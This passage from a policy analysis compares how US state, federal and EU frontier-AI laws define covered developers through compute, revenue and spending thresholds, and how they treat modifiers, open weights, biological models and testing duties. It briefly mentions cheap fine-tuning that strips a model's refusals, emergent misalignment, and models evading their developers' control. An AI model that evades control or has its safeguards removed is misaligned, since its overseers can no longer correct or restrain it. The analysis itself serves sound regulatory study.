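| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Same as California |
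| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 (presumption) | None |
| EU AI Act, any general-purpose model | Over 10^23, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text (indicative) | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months |
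| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year |

The revenue figures include affiliates, which are companies under common control with the developer. Under the state laws, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold is still a "frontier developer" with lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

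The states' compute threshold matches the one in the 2023 order, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Morrison Foerster's summary of the Illinois law, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, gives both the compute and the revenue figures in the table. The version of New York's law that Governor Hochul first signed used the cost of computing instead of revenue, and the National Law Review describes how she got the legislature to agree to California's revenue figure.

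The federal bill also uses the term "large frontier developer", but applies it to a different group of companies. Its revenue threshold is $50 million over 36 months, or about $17 million a year, which is a thirtieth of the states' figure, but the company must also have spent $1 billion on AI. The US House of Representatives text requires recalculation on the first day of every month, whereas the states use the previous calendar year.

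The Kill Switch Act is unusual in stating its compute test in dollars. To compare it with the others, suppose that a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys 40 million hours, or about 5.8 × 10^25 operations, which lies between the EU and state thresholds. If the price of computing halves, the same money buys about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A dollar threshold therefore allows more computation as hardware improves, which keeps the number of covered models down. It is also less predictable for developers, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the market price.

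The laws also differ in how the figures can change. California's department can only recommend changes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Secretary to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so its initial figures might not last long. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only increase them. Lori Trahan's office (2026) presents this power as a way to calibrate the law to developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But the Under Secretary could use it to remove harmless models from the law's scope, not to add dangerous ones. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold because they let developers reach the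 same ability with less computation.

### How well compute tracks danger

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by a research organisation that tracks AI models, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it score better on benchmarks. Those scores are good evidence of general ability but weaker evidence of danger, because a benchmark of reasoning or coding doesn't measure how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. Ability and danger probably rise together among general models trained on similar data, but they need not among specialised ones, which is presumably why the 2023 order set its compute threshold for biological models a thousand times lower.

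The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Its guidelines give the example of a model trained only to play chess, which could use 10^24 operations, ten times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and still do nothing else. The Commission treats such a model as outside the law. It also allows for the opposite case, an unusually capable model below the threshold. A compute threshold is also partly a way to select which developers are covered. The Commission changed the 10^23 figure after a public consultation because its smaller examples came from academic groups and research nonprofits that it did not want to regulate.

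Better training methods weaken the link between computation and ability over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but its developer would have no duties under the American thresholds. California's legislature anticipated something like this in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

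The opposite complaint is that a fixed compute threshold covers too many models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, so a run that matches today's largest would use about a hundredth of the compute of the largest in three years. Whether the threshold should rise too depends on its purpose. If the aim is to watch for abilities that nobody has seen before, only the leading models matter, and the threshold should rise with them. If the aim is to stop models from helping with weapons, a model doesn't become safer because its rivals have grown. Raising the threshold then requires showing each time that models of that size have proved harmless or that defences have caught up.

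A developer can deliberately stay below the compute threshold. It can stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). It can also spend more computation when the model answers questions, which improves the answers but doesn't count as training. Few outsiders could detect an underestimate of training compute, because the records belong to the developer and perhaps its cloud provider. SB 53 closes one gap by covering anyone who has started training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, so a developer cannot avoid the law by saying that the run is unfinished.

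Training compute is still the best first filter available. It is easy to estimate, developers know it roughly in advance, and models trained with far more than 10^26 floating-point operations are among the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. However, a model below that threshold is not necessarily safe.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue tests pick out companies that can afford to comply. Companies already measure their revenue, and listed companies publish it, so these tests are relatively simple and easy to verify. But they miss well-funded companies with little revenue yet, and they take effect late. A start-up that first passes $500 million in the spring of 2027 wouldn't become a large frontier developer in California until January 2028. They can also count revenue unrelated to AI, since the states use the total for the corporate group. The Kill Switch Act counts only revenue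 from the covered technology, which is fairer but harder to check. If a company sells office software with a built-in assistant, for example, somebody has to decide how much of the price belongs to the assistant.

The simplest way to avoid a revenue test is to put the model in a subsidiary that earns nothing, which the rules on affiliates exist to prevent. SB 53 covers direct and indirect control, but the FRONTIER Act's definition refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, and worth correcting before a company exploits it. A large company could also fund a developer without controlling it, and none of the definitions would cover that arrangement.

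A spending test covers start-ups that a revenue test would miss, because training a large model costs money whether or not anyone buys the result. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts a company has paid or incurred for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. The list doesn't include serving the finished model to customers. Companies often use the same chips for training and serving, so they would have to divide the costs between the two and would have some room to choose a split that favors them. A developer that gets free computing from an investor might argue that it hasn't paid or incurred anything for it.

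The upper tier's spending threshold of $10 billion over 36 months is easier to reach than it looks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but even a quarter of it would exceed the threshold in one year.

The FRONTIER Act weakens its spending test by covering only companies that also meet a revenue test. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has probably already spent a great deal, so the main practical effect of the revenue test is to exempt developers that have spent heavily but sold little.

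### Capability tests and designation

A law could cover any model that scores above a set level on an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. This would catch small, distilled and specialised models that a compute threshold misses. The definitions in the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order both include a criterion based on capability.

As with the 2023 order, every developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applies, including the great majority whose models are harmless, and none could find out before training. A company that wants to stay outside the law could also deliberately weaken the test by asking few questions, leaving the model's refusals switched on or giving it no tools. An independent tester would reduce this problem but add expense.

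A sensible compromise is to use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must run a short capability test, and the test result to decide which of them take on the full duties. Of the instruments in the table, the EU's comes closest, but its compute threshold triggers the duties, and the provider must then argue that they shouldn't apply. The Commission has left room to move further in this direction by using benchmarks to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

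Designation lets an official add a model that every formula has missed. The European Commission must base its designations on criteria in an annex to the AI Act, and the provider can contest the decision. Designation is the most flexible of the five tests and the hardest for a developer to evade. But it works only if the official knows about the model, usually after release, so a model that a company uses only internally could escape designation for a long time. Officials also gain discretion over which companies to burden, which they could use against a company that is out of favour. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would limit that risk but would also slow the process. Designation works best as a supplement to a numerical threshold.

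### How many models exceed the lines

Counts are estimates because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models it recorded for 2023. The first model in its data to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the 2023 order's threshold was higher than any model known at the time had reached.

Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios for 2027 ranging from 10 to 80. Its median forecast for 2030 is 235, with scenarios from 61 to 528. In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* stated that only a handful of models exceeded that threshold. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median, though not with its conservative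 scenario, and a law firm's passing remark is weak evidence of the true number. The firm's projections for 2027 and 2030 match Epoch AI's, so they aren't a separate estimate.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 103 to 306 foundation models will exceed the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) by the end of 2028. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that likely exceeded 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable enough for its main dataset.

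These figures count models, and the number of companies is smaller because one developer may release several models a year. But Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions as one. For example, it treats the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that requires a new report for each substantially modified version would therefore require more reports than these counts suggest.

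Epoch AI warns that regulators will need either to cope with many models or to raise the compute threshold. Another option is a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Only about three notable models a year have typically met this threshold, and the median forecast for 2030 is 11. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which companies keep secret. A regulator could solve this by publishing a figure each year based on developers' confidential reports.

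### Three invented companies

The giant is the company that trained the 2.4 × 10^26 model. It had revenue of $30 billion last year and $60 billion over the past 36 months, and it spent $45 billion on AI development in those 36 months. It earns several billion dollars a year from selling access to the model.

The start-up has raised a lot of money. It used 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model. Over 36 months, it has spent $3 billion on AI and brought in $40 million in revenue.

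The distiller used a large model's outputs to train a small one with 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens, for a total of 6 × 10^23 operations. The small model does nearly as well as the large one on the biology exam from the opening example. The small model has been a commercial success, and the company earned $800 million last year.

All three offer their models in the EU and in the three states. The Kill Switch Act row uses the chip price and speed assumed above.

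| Instrument | Giant | Start-up | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110's compute test | Above | Above | Below |
| California, New York, Illinois | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, with lighter duties | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed | General-purpose model; systemic risk only if the Commission designates it |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large tier | Below both tiers | Not covered |
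| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered (about $420 million of computing) | Not covered (about $260 million of computing, too little revenue) | Not covered (about $1 million of computing) |

Every law covers the giant, so the choice of threshold matters mainly for the other two developers. The start-up has a model in the same class as the giant's, but among the laws in force and bills still pending, only EU law imposes the full set of duties on it. Its spending is three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but its revenue falls $10 million short. The start-up would be in the bill's large tier if meeting either test were enough, but the bill requires both.

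The distiller is the harder case because no American law covers it, even though its product may be the most dangerous for its size. Its $800 million in revenue does not bring it under the state laws, because the states apply the revenue test only to developers that have already passed the compute test. The large model's training compute does not clearly count towards the small model's total either. The state laws add together the compute used for the original training run and for later modifications to a preceding model, but the distiller trained a separate model from scratch.

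New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The definition in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not distillation. Restoring the original clause would probably go too far, since distillation is a routine way to make cheap models and most of them are harmless. A narrower clause could cover a distilled model only if the larger model it was trained from had crossed a danger threshold in its developer's own evaluations. A distiller that bought access to the larger model from another company might not know whether it had, so the clause would also have to let the distiller rely on what that company had published.

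### The burden on small firms

The usual objection to mandates is that they protect incumbents. Writing a framework, hiring evaluators and paying an auditor cost roughly the same whether a company has a hundred employees or ten thousand, so the burden is proportionally heaviest on the smallest companies. The largest developers already do much of this work, so they might welcome rules that cost them little and keep rivals out.

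Supporters reply that the tiers already spare small firms. SB 53's findings state an aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider the burden on small businesses whenever the definitions change. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill focuses on the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. In New York, only large frontier developers file disclosure statements and share the cost of the office that administers the law.

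This reply is largely right for now. A company with a few dozen employees and a modest model has no duties under any of the American laws, and even the lighter state duties begin only after a training run that few companies can pay for. But Franklin's claim will become less true if the compute threshold stays where it is and more than 200 models pass it by 2030. Small firms would then depend mostly on the revenue and spending tests to exempt them.

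The tiers also impose several duties at once when a company crosses the revenue threshold. A frontier developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million must have a framework, give the state regular summaries of internal risk and, in Illinois, undergo an annual outside audit. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the audit duty until 90 days after a company first qualifies or until January 2028, whichever is later. A company could still put off a sale or an acquisition to stay under the threshold, but at that size the duties are unlikely to cost more than the growth is worth.

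An audit can seem far more burdensome when its cost is compared with a company's revenue than with its AI spending. Suppose an audit costs $5 million, a hypothetical figure. For a company that has just entered the FRONTIER Act's large tier, that is about 30% of its average yearly revenue, but only 0.5% of the $1 billion it must have spent on AI to get there. Spending is the fairer comparison for a young company, because the investors who paid for the training run can also pay for the audit.

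## Actors other than frontier companies

Universities, non-profits and government laboratories also train AI models, individuals modify existing ones, and cloud providers rent out computing hardware. Whether a law applies to these actors often depends on the noun it uses for the parties it covers.

### "Company", "person" and "provider"

The 2023 executive order required reports from "companies" developing powerful models, a word most people would not apply to a university. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register, defined "company" to include any organised group of persons, whether or not it seeks a profit, and said the term may include academic institutions and research centres. The proposed reporting duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", a term that also included individual citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the country. The order had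 mentioned individuals only as owners of large computing clusters, so a lone developer could have argued that the proposal went further than the order allowed. Drafters can avoid this problem by defining one term and using it throughout.

New York's law applies to any "person", which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines to include individuals, companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". The law therefore covers a non-profit or an individual who trains a frontier model, but not a federal laboratory. Its exemption for universities applies only to accredited institutions "in New York state", and only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Read literally, the exemption would not cover a Massachusetts university whose researchers ran their model in New York. A New York university that sold access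 to its model would probably lose the exemption for that activity. The law also exempts the Empire AI consortium, which provides computing to the state's research institutions, and does not limit that exemption to research.

California's SB 53 has no exemption for universities (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). This matters little at present because few universities could pay for 10^26 operations. But a private university that did so might fall into the upper tier, because tuition fees and a teaching hospital could take its revenue past $500 million.

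The EU AI Act applies to a "provider", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body, so the Act can cover governments as well as individuals. But a provider has duties for a general-purpose model only once it places the model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Act therefore covers a university that sells access to its model but not one that keeps the model to itself. It is less clear whether the Act covers a professor who puts a model online for anyone to download. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list uploading to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, but a university could argue that publishing research is not a commercial activity.

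### Research and national security exemptions

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development, so a company that also uses its research model to serve customers can't rely on it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains the other exclusion, which covers research, development and prototyping before release.

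The exclusion for work before release, read on its own, could defeat a duty to test before release, since all training at that stage is development work. The Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating a model's life cycle as beginning with its large initial training run. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which may be before training ends. A drafter who wants early testing should exempt research projects rather than the whole period before release.

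The defence exclusion covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. It mentions only systems, whereas the research exclusion mentions both systems and models. A company that supplied a general-purpose model only to a defence ministry might therefore still have duties for the model, although a court could easily decide otherwise. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, brings a military system back within the law if someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily. Whoever makes that change must bring the system into compliance. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, an interior ministry that uses one system against both foreign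 spies and organised crime would have to decide whether each use counted as national security.

Under New York's law, a private contractor that trains a model for the Pentagon is still a "person", but the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The contractor would need a safety framework, but it would not have to cover the model's main use.

Published frameworks and test summaries would show adversaries what a military model can do. This is a good reason for governments to exempt their militaries from publishing them, but a weaker reason to exempt them from testing. A stolen military model is as dangerous as a stolen commercial one, and its safeguards may be looser because the military wants the dangerous abilities. A better exemption would remove the duty to publish but require militaries to run the same tests and send the classified results to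 an inspector outside the unit that runs the model.

### When someone else modifies the model

Suppose one company trains a model, tests it and publishes a report. A second company fine-tunes the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, or trains it on virology papers so that it answers such requests better. A third builds the altered model into a product and may not know what the second company did. The published report no longer describes the model people are using, so someone should test it again.

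New York's law probably gives this duty to no one. The altered model is still a frontier model, because the original training run counts towards its computing total. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing, and the second company used very little. The first company has to report again only on modified versions that it deploys itself, and the third company trained nothing.

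In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model can itself become a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, so a company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify it becomes a provider, and one that uses 5 × 10^24 does not.

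If the original model carries systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must evaluate it and manage its risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* limits the documentation this provider must produce to the changes and the new training data.

The one-third rule gives odd results for very large models. The giant's model from the previous section took 2.4 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold for modifying it is 8 × 10^25. At the chip prices assumed there, a company could spend nearly $140 million on modifying the model and still not count as a provider. Yet a company that trained a new model from scratch with 10^25 operations, an eighth as many, would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

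For modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fallback line at a third of the relevant EU threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these figures without explaining that they are only a fallback. For the giant's model, the fallback line is 24 times lower than the normal one, so a modifier would have a strong reason to find out the model's actual training compute.

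The rule also allows two companies to divide a large training run between them. If the first uses 8 × 10^24 operations and the second adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the second company isn't a provider under the rule, because it used just under a third as many operations as the first, and the first company never crossed the threshold. Hacker and Holweg report in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the Commission had considered a further test for this case, but the Commission's published criterion contains only the one-third test.

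The more basic problem is that harmful changes can be cheap. Fine-tuning a model with 10^12 parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, a four-millionth of what the giant used. At the same assumed prices, that costs roughly $100, and that many tokens of well-chosen examples might remove many of the model's refusals. Some damage is accidental. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways on other tasks.

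One proposal would keep the one-third rule and add "consequence scanning", a short structured analysis of what a modification could make worse. If the scan found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little computation it had used. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, but connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's files would not. The original developer would also test the base model under standard conditions, and the modifier would test its own version in its intended setting. Comparing the results would show who introduced a fault.

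This is a better measure of danger than computation alone, but it relies on modifiers to assess themselves honestly, and someone who removes safeguards on purpose will not file a scan. It would also burden thousands of small firms whose changes are harmless. A narrower rule might catch most of the cases that matter by naming a few modifications, such as removing refusals or training on hazardous biology, and requiring anyone who distributes the modified model to repeat only the evaluations that the change affects.

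The original developer can do more when it keeps control of the weights. Many companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the data and the developer alters and hosts the model. The developer can test the altered version, watch how people use it and withdraw it. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that later guidance also takes operational control into account. Providers and licensees can also settle some responsibilities by contract, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends that they do so in advance. A licence might, for example, require the modifier to report large changes, though such a clause is of little use against an anonymous person who has downloaded the weights.

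### Open weights

The state laws do not exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. New York's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for use, modification or copying, so a frontier developer has to publish its transparency report by the time it posts the weights. However, the revenue test may limit the developer's duties, because a developer that gives its model away might earn very little.

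The EU exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU, but not from the rules on copyright and training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A provider whose licence prohibits commercial use would therefore not qualify. Models with systemic risk are also excluded.

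Testing before release matters much more when a model's weights are released openly. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model, it can add a filter, block a user or shut the model down. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot do any of these things to their copies. It also can't test every altered version, and may never hear of most of them. Duties that apply after release are much less effective too, because a developer can't report incidents it has no way of observing.

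But openness also has safety benefits. Outside researchers can look inside the model, repeat the developer's tests and publish what they find without asking for permission. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines to keep its data private, and people who defend computer networks can adapt it without depending on a supplier. Independent developers get abilities they could otherwise buy only from a few companies. The EU's exemption rests on similar reasoning about research, innovation and transparency, though the Commission notes that a developer can publish its weights and still reveal little about its training data.

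Defenders of open release also argue that the law should count only the danger a model adds to what people can already find. This is the right comparison in principle, but the baseline matters. New York excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer there can cite a textbook but not a rival's open model. Without this limit, developers could use each release to justify the next, and many small increases in danger might add up to a large one.

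The baseline also moves as open models catch up with closed ones, and the lag between them determines how useful tests of closed models are as a warning. If the lag is six months, officials who learn in January that a closed model can help a novice make a pathogen have until about July before anyone can download something similar. They could use the time to strengthen defences or to warn open developers about what to test. If the lag is a few weeks, the warning is much less useful. Officials need to measure the lag on dangerous tasks specifically, because the lag on general benchmarks is a rough guide at best. An open model might catch up in programming long before it does in virology.

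A mandate should therefore apply the same tests to open and closed models but judge the results differently. Before an open release, testers should fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as someone will do after release, and then measure what it can do. If the model still falls below the danger threshold, the developer should be free to publish it. If it doesn't, safeguards that would be adequate for a hosted model are not enough, and the developer should keep the weights private or restrict who gets them. The EU guidelines let developers make reasonable checks on who is downloading a model without losing the open-source exemption, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for example by nationality. Such checks slow the spread of a model but can't stop a recipient from passing it on.

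### Cloud providers and foreign developers

The 2023 order required anyone who owned or acquired a large enough cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained any models. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The state laws have no such requirement and place their duties on developers, so a company that only rents out machines has no duties under them. A cloud provider can't test a customer's model without access to it, and customers would object to giving it access. But the provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. A duty to keep these records and produce them on request would let a regulator check a developer's estimate of its training compute with little effort.

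Whether a law covers a foreign developer depends on the location of either the developer or the model. The Commerce proposal used the developer's location. It covered entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It did not cover a foreign company that trained its model abroad, even if millions of Americans used the model.

EU duties depend on where a model is supplied, so a developer anywhere in the world has them if its model reaches the EU market, even as part of another company's product. The developer must appoint a representative in the EU before release unless the open-source exemption applies. It can avoid these duties if its terms clearly exclude the EU, but then the company that built the product becomes the model's provider. A small European firm could therefore take on the duties for a model that it did not train and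 may not be able to examine.

New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, wherever the developer is based. MultiState suggests that limiting the law to these models may help it survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade across their borders. The word "operating" is broad enough that a Chinese model arguably operates in New York if someone in Brooklyn runs a downloaded copy, but it is doubtful that a court would hold the developer responsible if it had no other connection with the state. A regulator can pressure a foreign company that has customers or property in its territory, but it has very little power over one that only posts weights online.

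The table assumes in each case that the model is general-purpose and above the relevant compute threshold.

| Actor | Commerce proposal, 2024 | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Covered | Exempt for academic research if in New York; other private universities covered | Covered if it places the model on the market; pure research excluded |
| Non-profit or individual | Covered | Covered | Covered if they place the model on the market |
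| Government laboratory | Unclear | Not covered | Covered if it places the model on the market; systems used only for defence or national security excluded |
| Modifier | Covered if its own training run is above the threshold | Probably covered only if its own computing is above the threshold | Covered above a third of the original compute |
| Publisher of open weights | Covered | Covered | Covered; lighter duties below the systemic-risk level |
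| Cloud provider | Covered if it has a large enough cluster | Not covered | Not covered for hosting alone |
| Foreign developer | Covered if organised or located in the US | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Covered if the model reaches the EU market |

### Biological design models

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use them to predict what a protein does or to design a new one, which could speed up work on vaccines and medicines. The same ability might help someone make a virus more dangerous. These models are the hardest case for a mandate because they are often developed by academic laboratories and require little computation.

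A university laboratory that trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion units of genetic sequence would use about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, by the standard formula. At the prices used above, this would cost roughly $220,000, which a research grant could cover, while a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million.

The 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, would have covered the laboratory's model. The Commerce proposal left biological models to a separate survey, and the federal effort ended with the order. The state laws don't cover the model because it is far below their compute threshold. It is probably also too narrow to count as a "foundation model", since it produces only genetic sequences. It doesn't meet the EU's indicative test for a general-purpose model either, because it doesn't generate language, images or video. The Commission,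 which can designate only general-purpose models, can't easily extend the rules to it by designation.

The danger this leaves is uncertain. A model of this kind is probably more useful to a trained virologist than to a novice. Turning a design into a working pathogen would still take materials, equipment and skill, and many designs would fail. But the number of people with the skill is not tiny, and the worst outcome is very bad.

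The type of training data is a better guide than compute alone to which models a mandate should cover. Lowering the general compute threshold to 10^23 would cover hundreds of harmless language models, and even a threshold for biological models alone would mostly catch useful research on crops, enzymes and human proteins. A mandate could instead apply only to models that exceed a modest compute threshold and were either trained on sequences from viruses that infect humans or designed to predict how such viruses spread or evade immunity. Developers could avoid the duty by leaving out the viral data, which would itself reduce the risk. Publishing the weights would weaken this protection, because someone else could fine-tune the model on the missing data.

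The tests also need adapting for sequence models. A chatbot can refuse a request and answer an examiner's questions about laboratory work, but a sequence model has no comparable way to refuse, and it produces genetic code that only a specialist can assess. Making the most dangerous designs in a laboratory to see if they work would create the hazard that the test is meant to prevent.

### What research can afford

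Even modest duties are a heavy burden for a small laboratory. The Commerce Department estimated that its reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. It expected at most 15 companies to report, and with that many, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one person's time. A large company could easily absorb this, but in a laboratory of five people it could delay a doctoral thesis. The estimate also excludes the cost of running any tests. If the requirements are too demanding, laboratories may drop useful projects or leave the work to companies, which publish less.

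Funders could impose lighter conditions without new legislation. A research agency could require a short risk assessment before it pays for training on hazardous data, and another before the laboratory publishes the model's weights. Most academic laboratories depend on grants, so losing one would be a serious penalty. These conditions wouldn't reach laboratories with private funding or those in other countries, and reviewers might approve proposals as a formality unless some of them understood both biology and machine learning.

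A shared testing service would deal with the lack of expertise. A public body could employ a few specialists, keep the sensitive test materials in one secure place and test models for any university that asked. The laboratory would submit its model and receive a result without holding the dangerous data. The main risk is delay. If testing takes six months, researchers will see the service as a licensing office. It therefore needs a deadline, after which the laboratory can publish unless the service has raised a specific concern.

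## What must be tested, and when

A law can cover the right developers and still let them run weak tests. The American state laws leave nearly every choice about testing to the developer. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test to the standard of current research, and a code of practice explains what that involves.

### How much the laws prescribe

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's rules on testing, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the review of assessments before the developer deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", the use of outside assessors, and the risks of internal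 use. The section does not directly order the developer to test a model, but the developer must carry out whatever assessment its framework promises, whether that is a 200-question biology exam before each release or only a discussion among senior staff. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

New York uses the same verbs, but the New York State Senate text requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A Californian developer might say that its "approach" to outside assessment is to use it seldom. That answer would be a little harder to defend under New York's wording, though no court has interpreted either phrase. Illinois copied California's wording, but its framework duty starts only on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to the National Law Review. The engrossed text of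 the Illinois General Assembly contains no such delay for the risk assessment summaries that accompany a new model, so in 2027 a large developer might have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. In practice, it will usually have a framework already because California requires one.

The state laws also limit what a developer has to look for. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. In the New York and Illinois texts, the harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind. The model must either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious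 crime with no meaningful human oversight. The oversight condition leaves a gap. A developer could argue that it need not test whether a model can coach a human hacker through an attack, because the model would be working under human direction.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The provider must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. A provider that ran no adversarial tests would break the law regardless of its own policy. But the article doesn't specify any particular test, threshold or amount of effort.

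Most of that detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and it isn't conclusive proof that a provider has met the law. A provider that neither follows the Code nor complies with a European standard must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Signatories commit to "conduct at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for four named risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's cyberattack risk includes making attacks easier for malicious people, so it covers the hacker's coach.

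The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, which it defines as what providers accept among themselves. Companies therefore can't lower the standard by agreeing on poor tests. But nobody can look the standard up, so in a dispute, experts would have to argue about what was at the forefront of research in a particular month.

| Instrument | Operative words | Who chooses the tests | Who sets the danger threshold | When the developer must stop |
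|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | Developer | Developer | When its framework requires it |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Developer | Developer | When its framework requires it |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | When its framework requires it |
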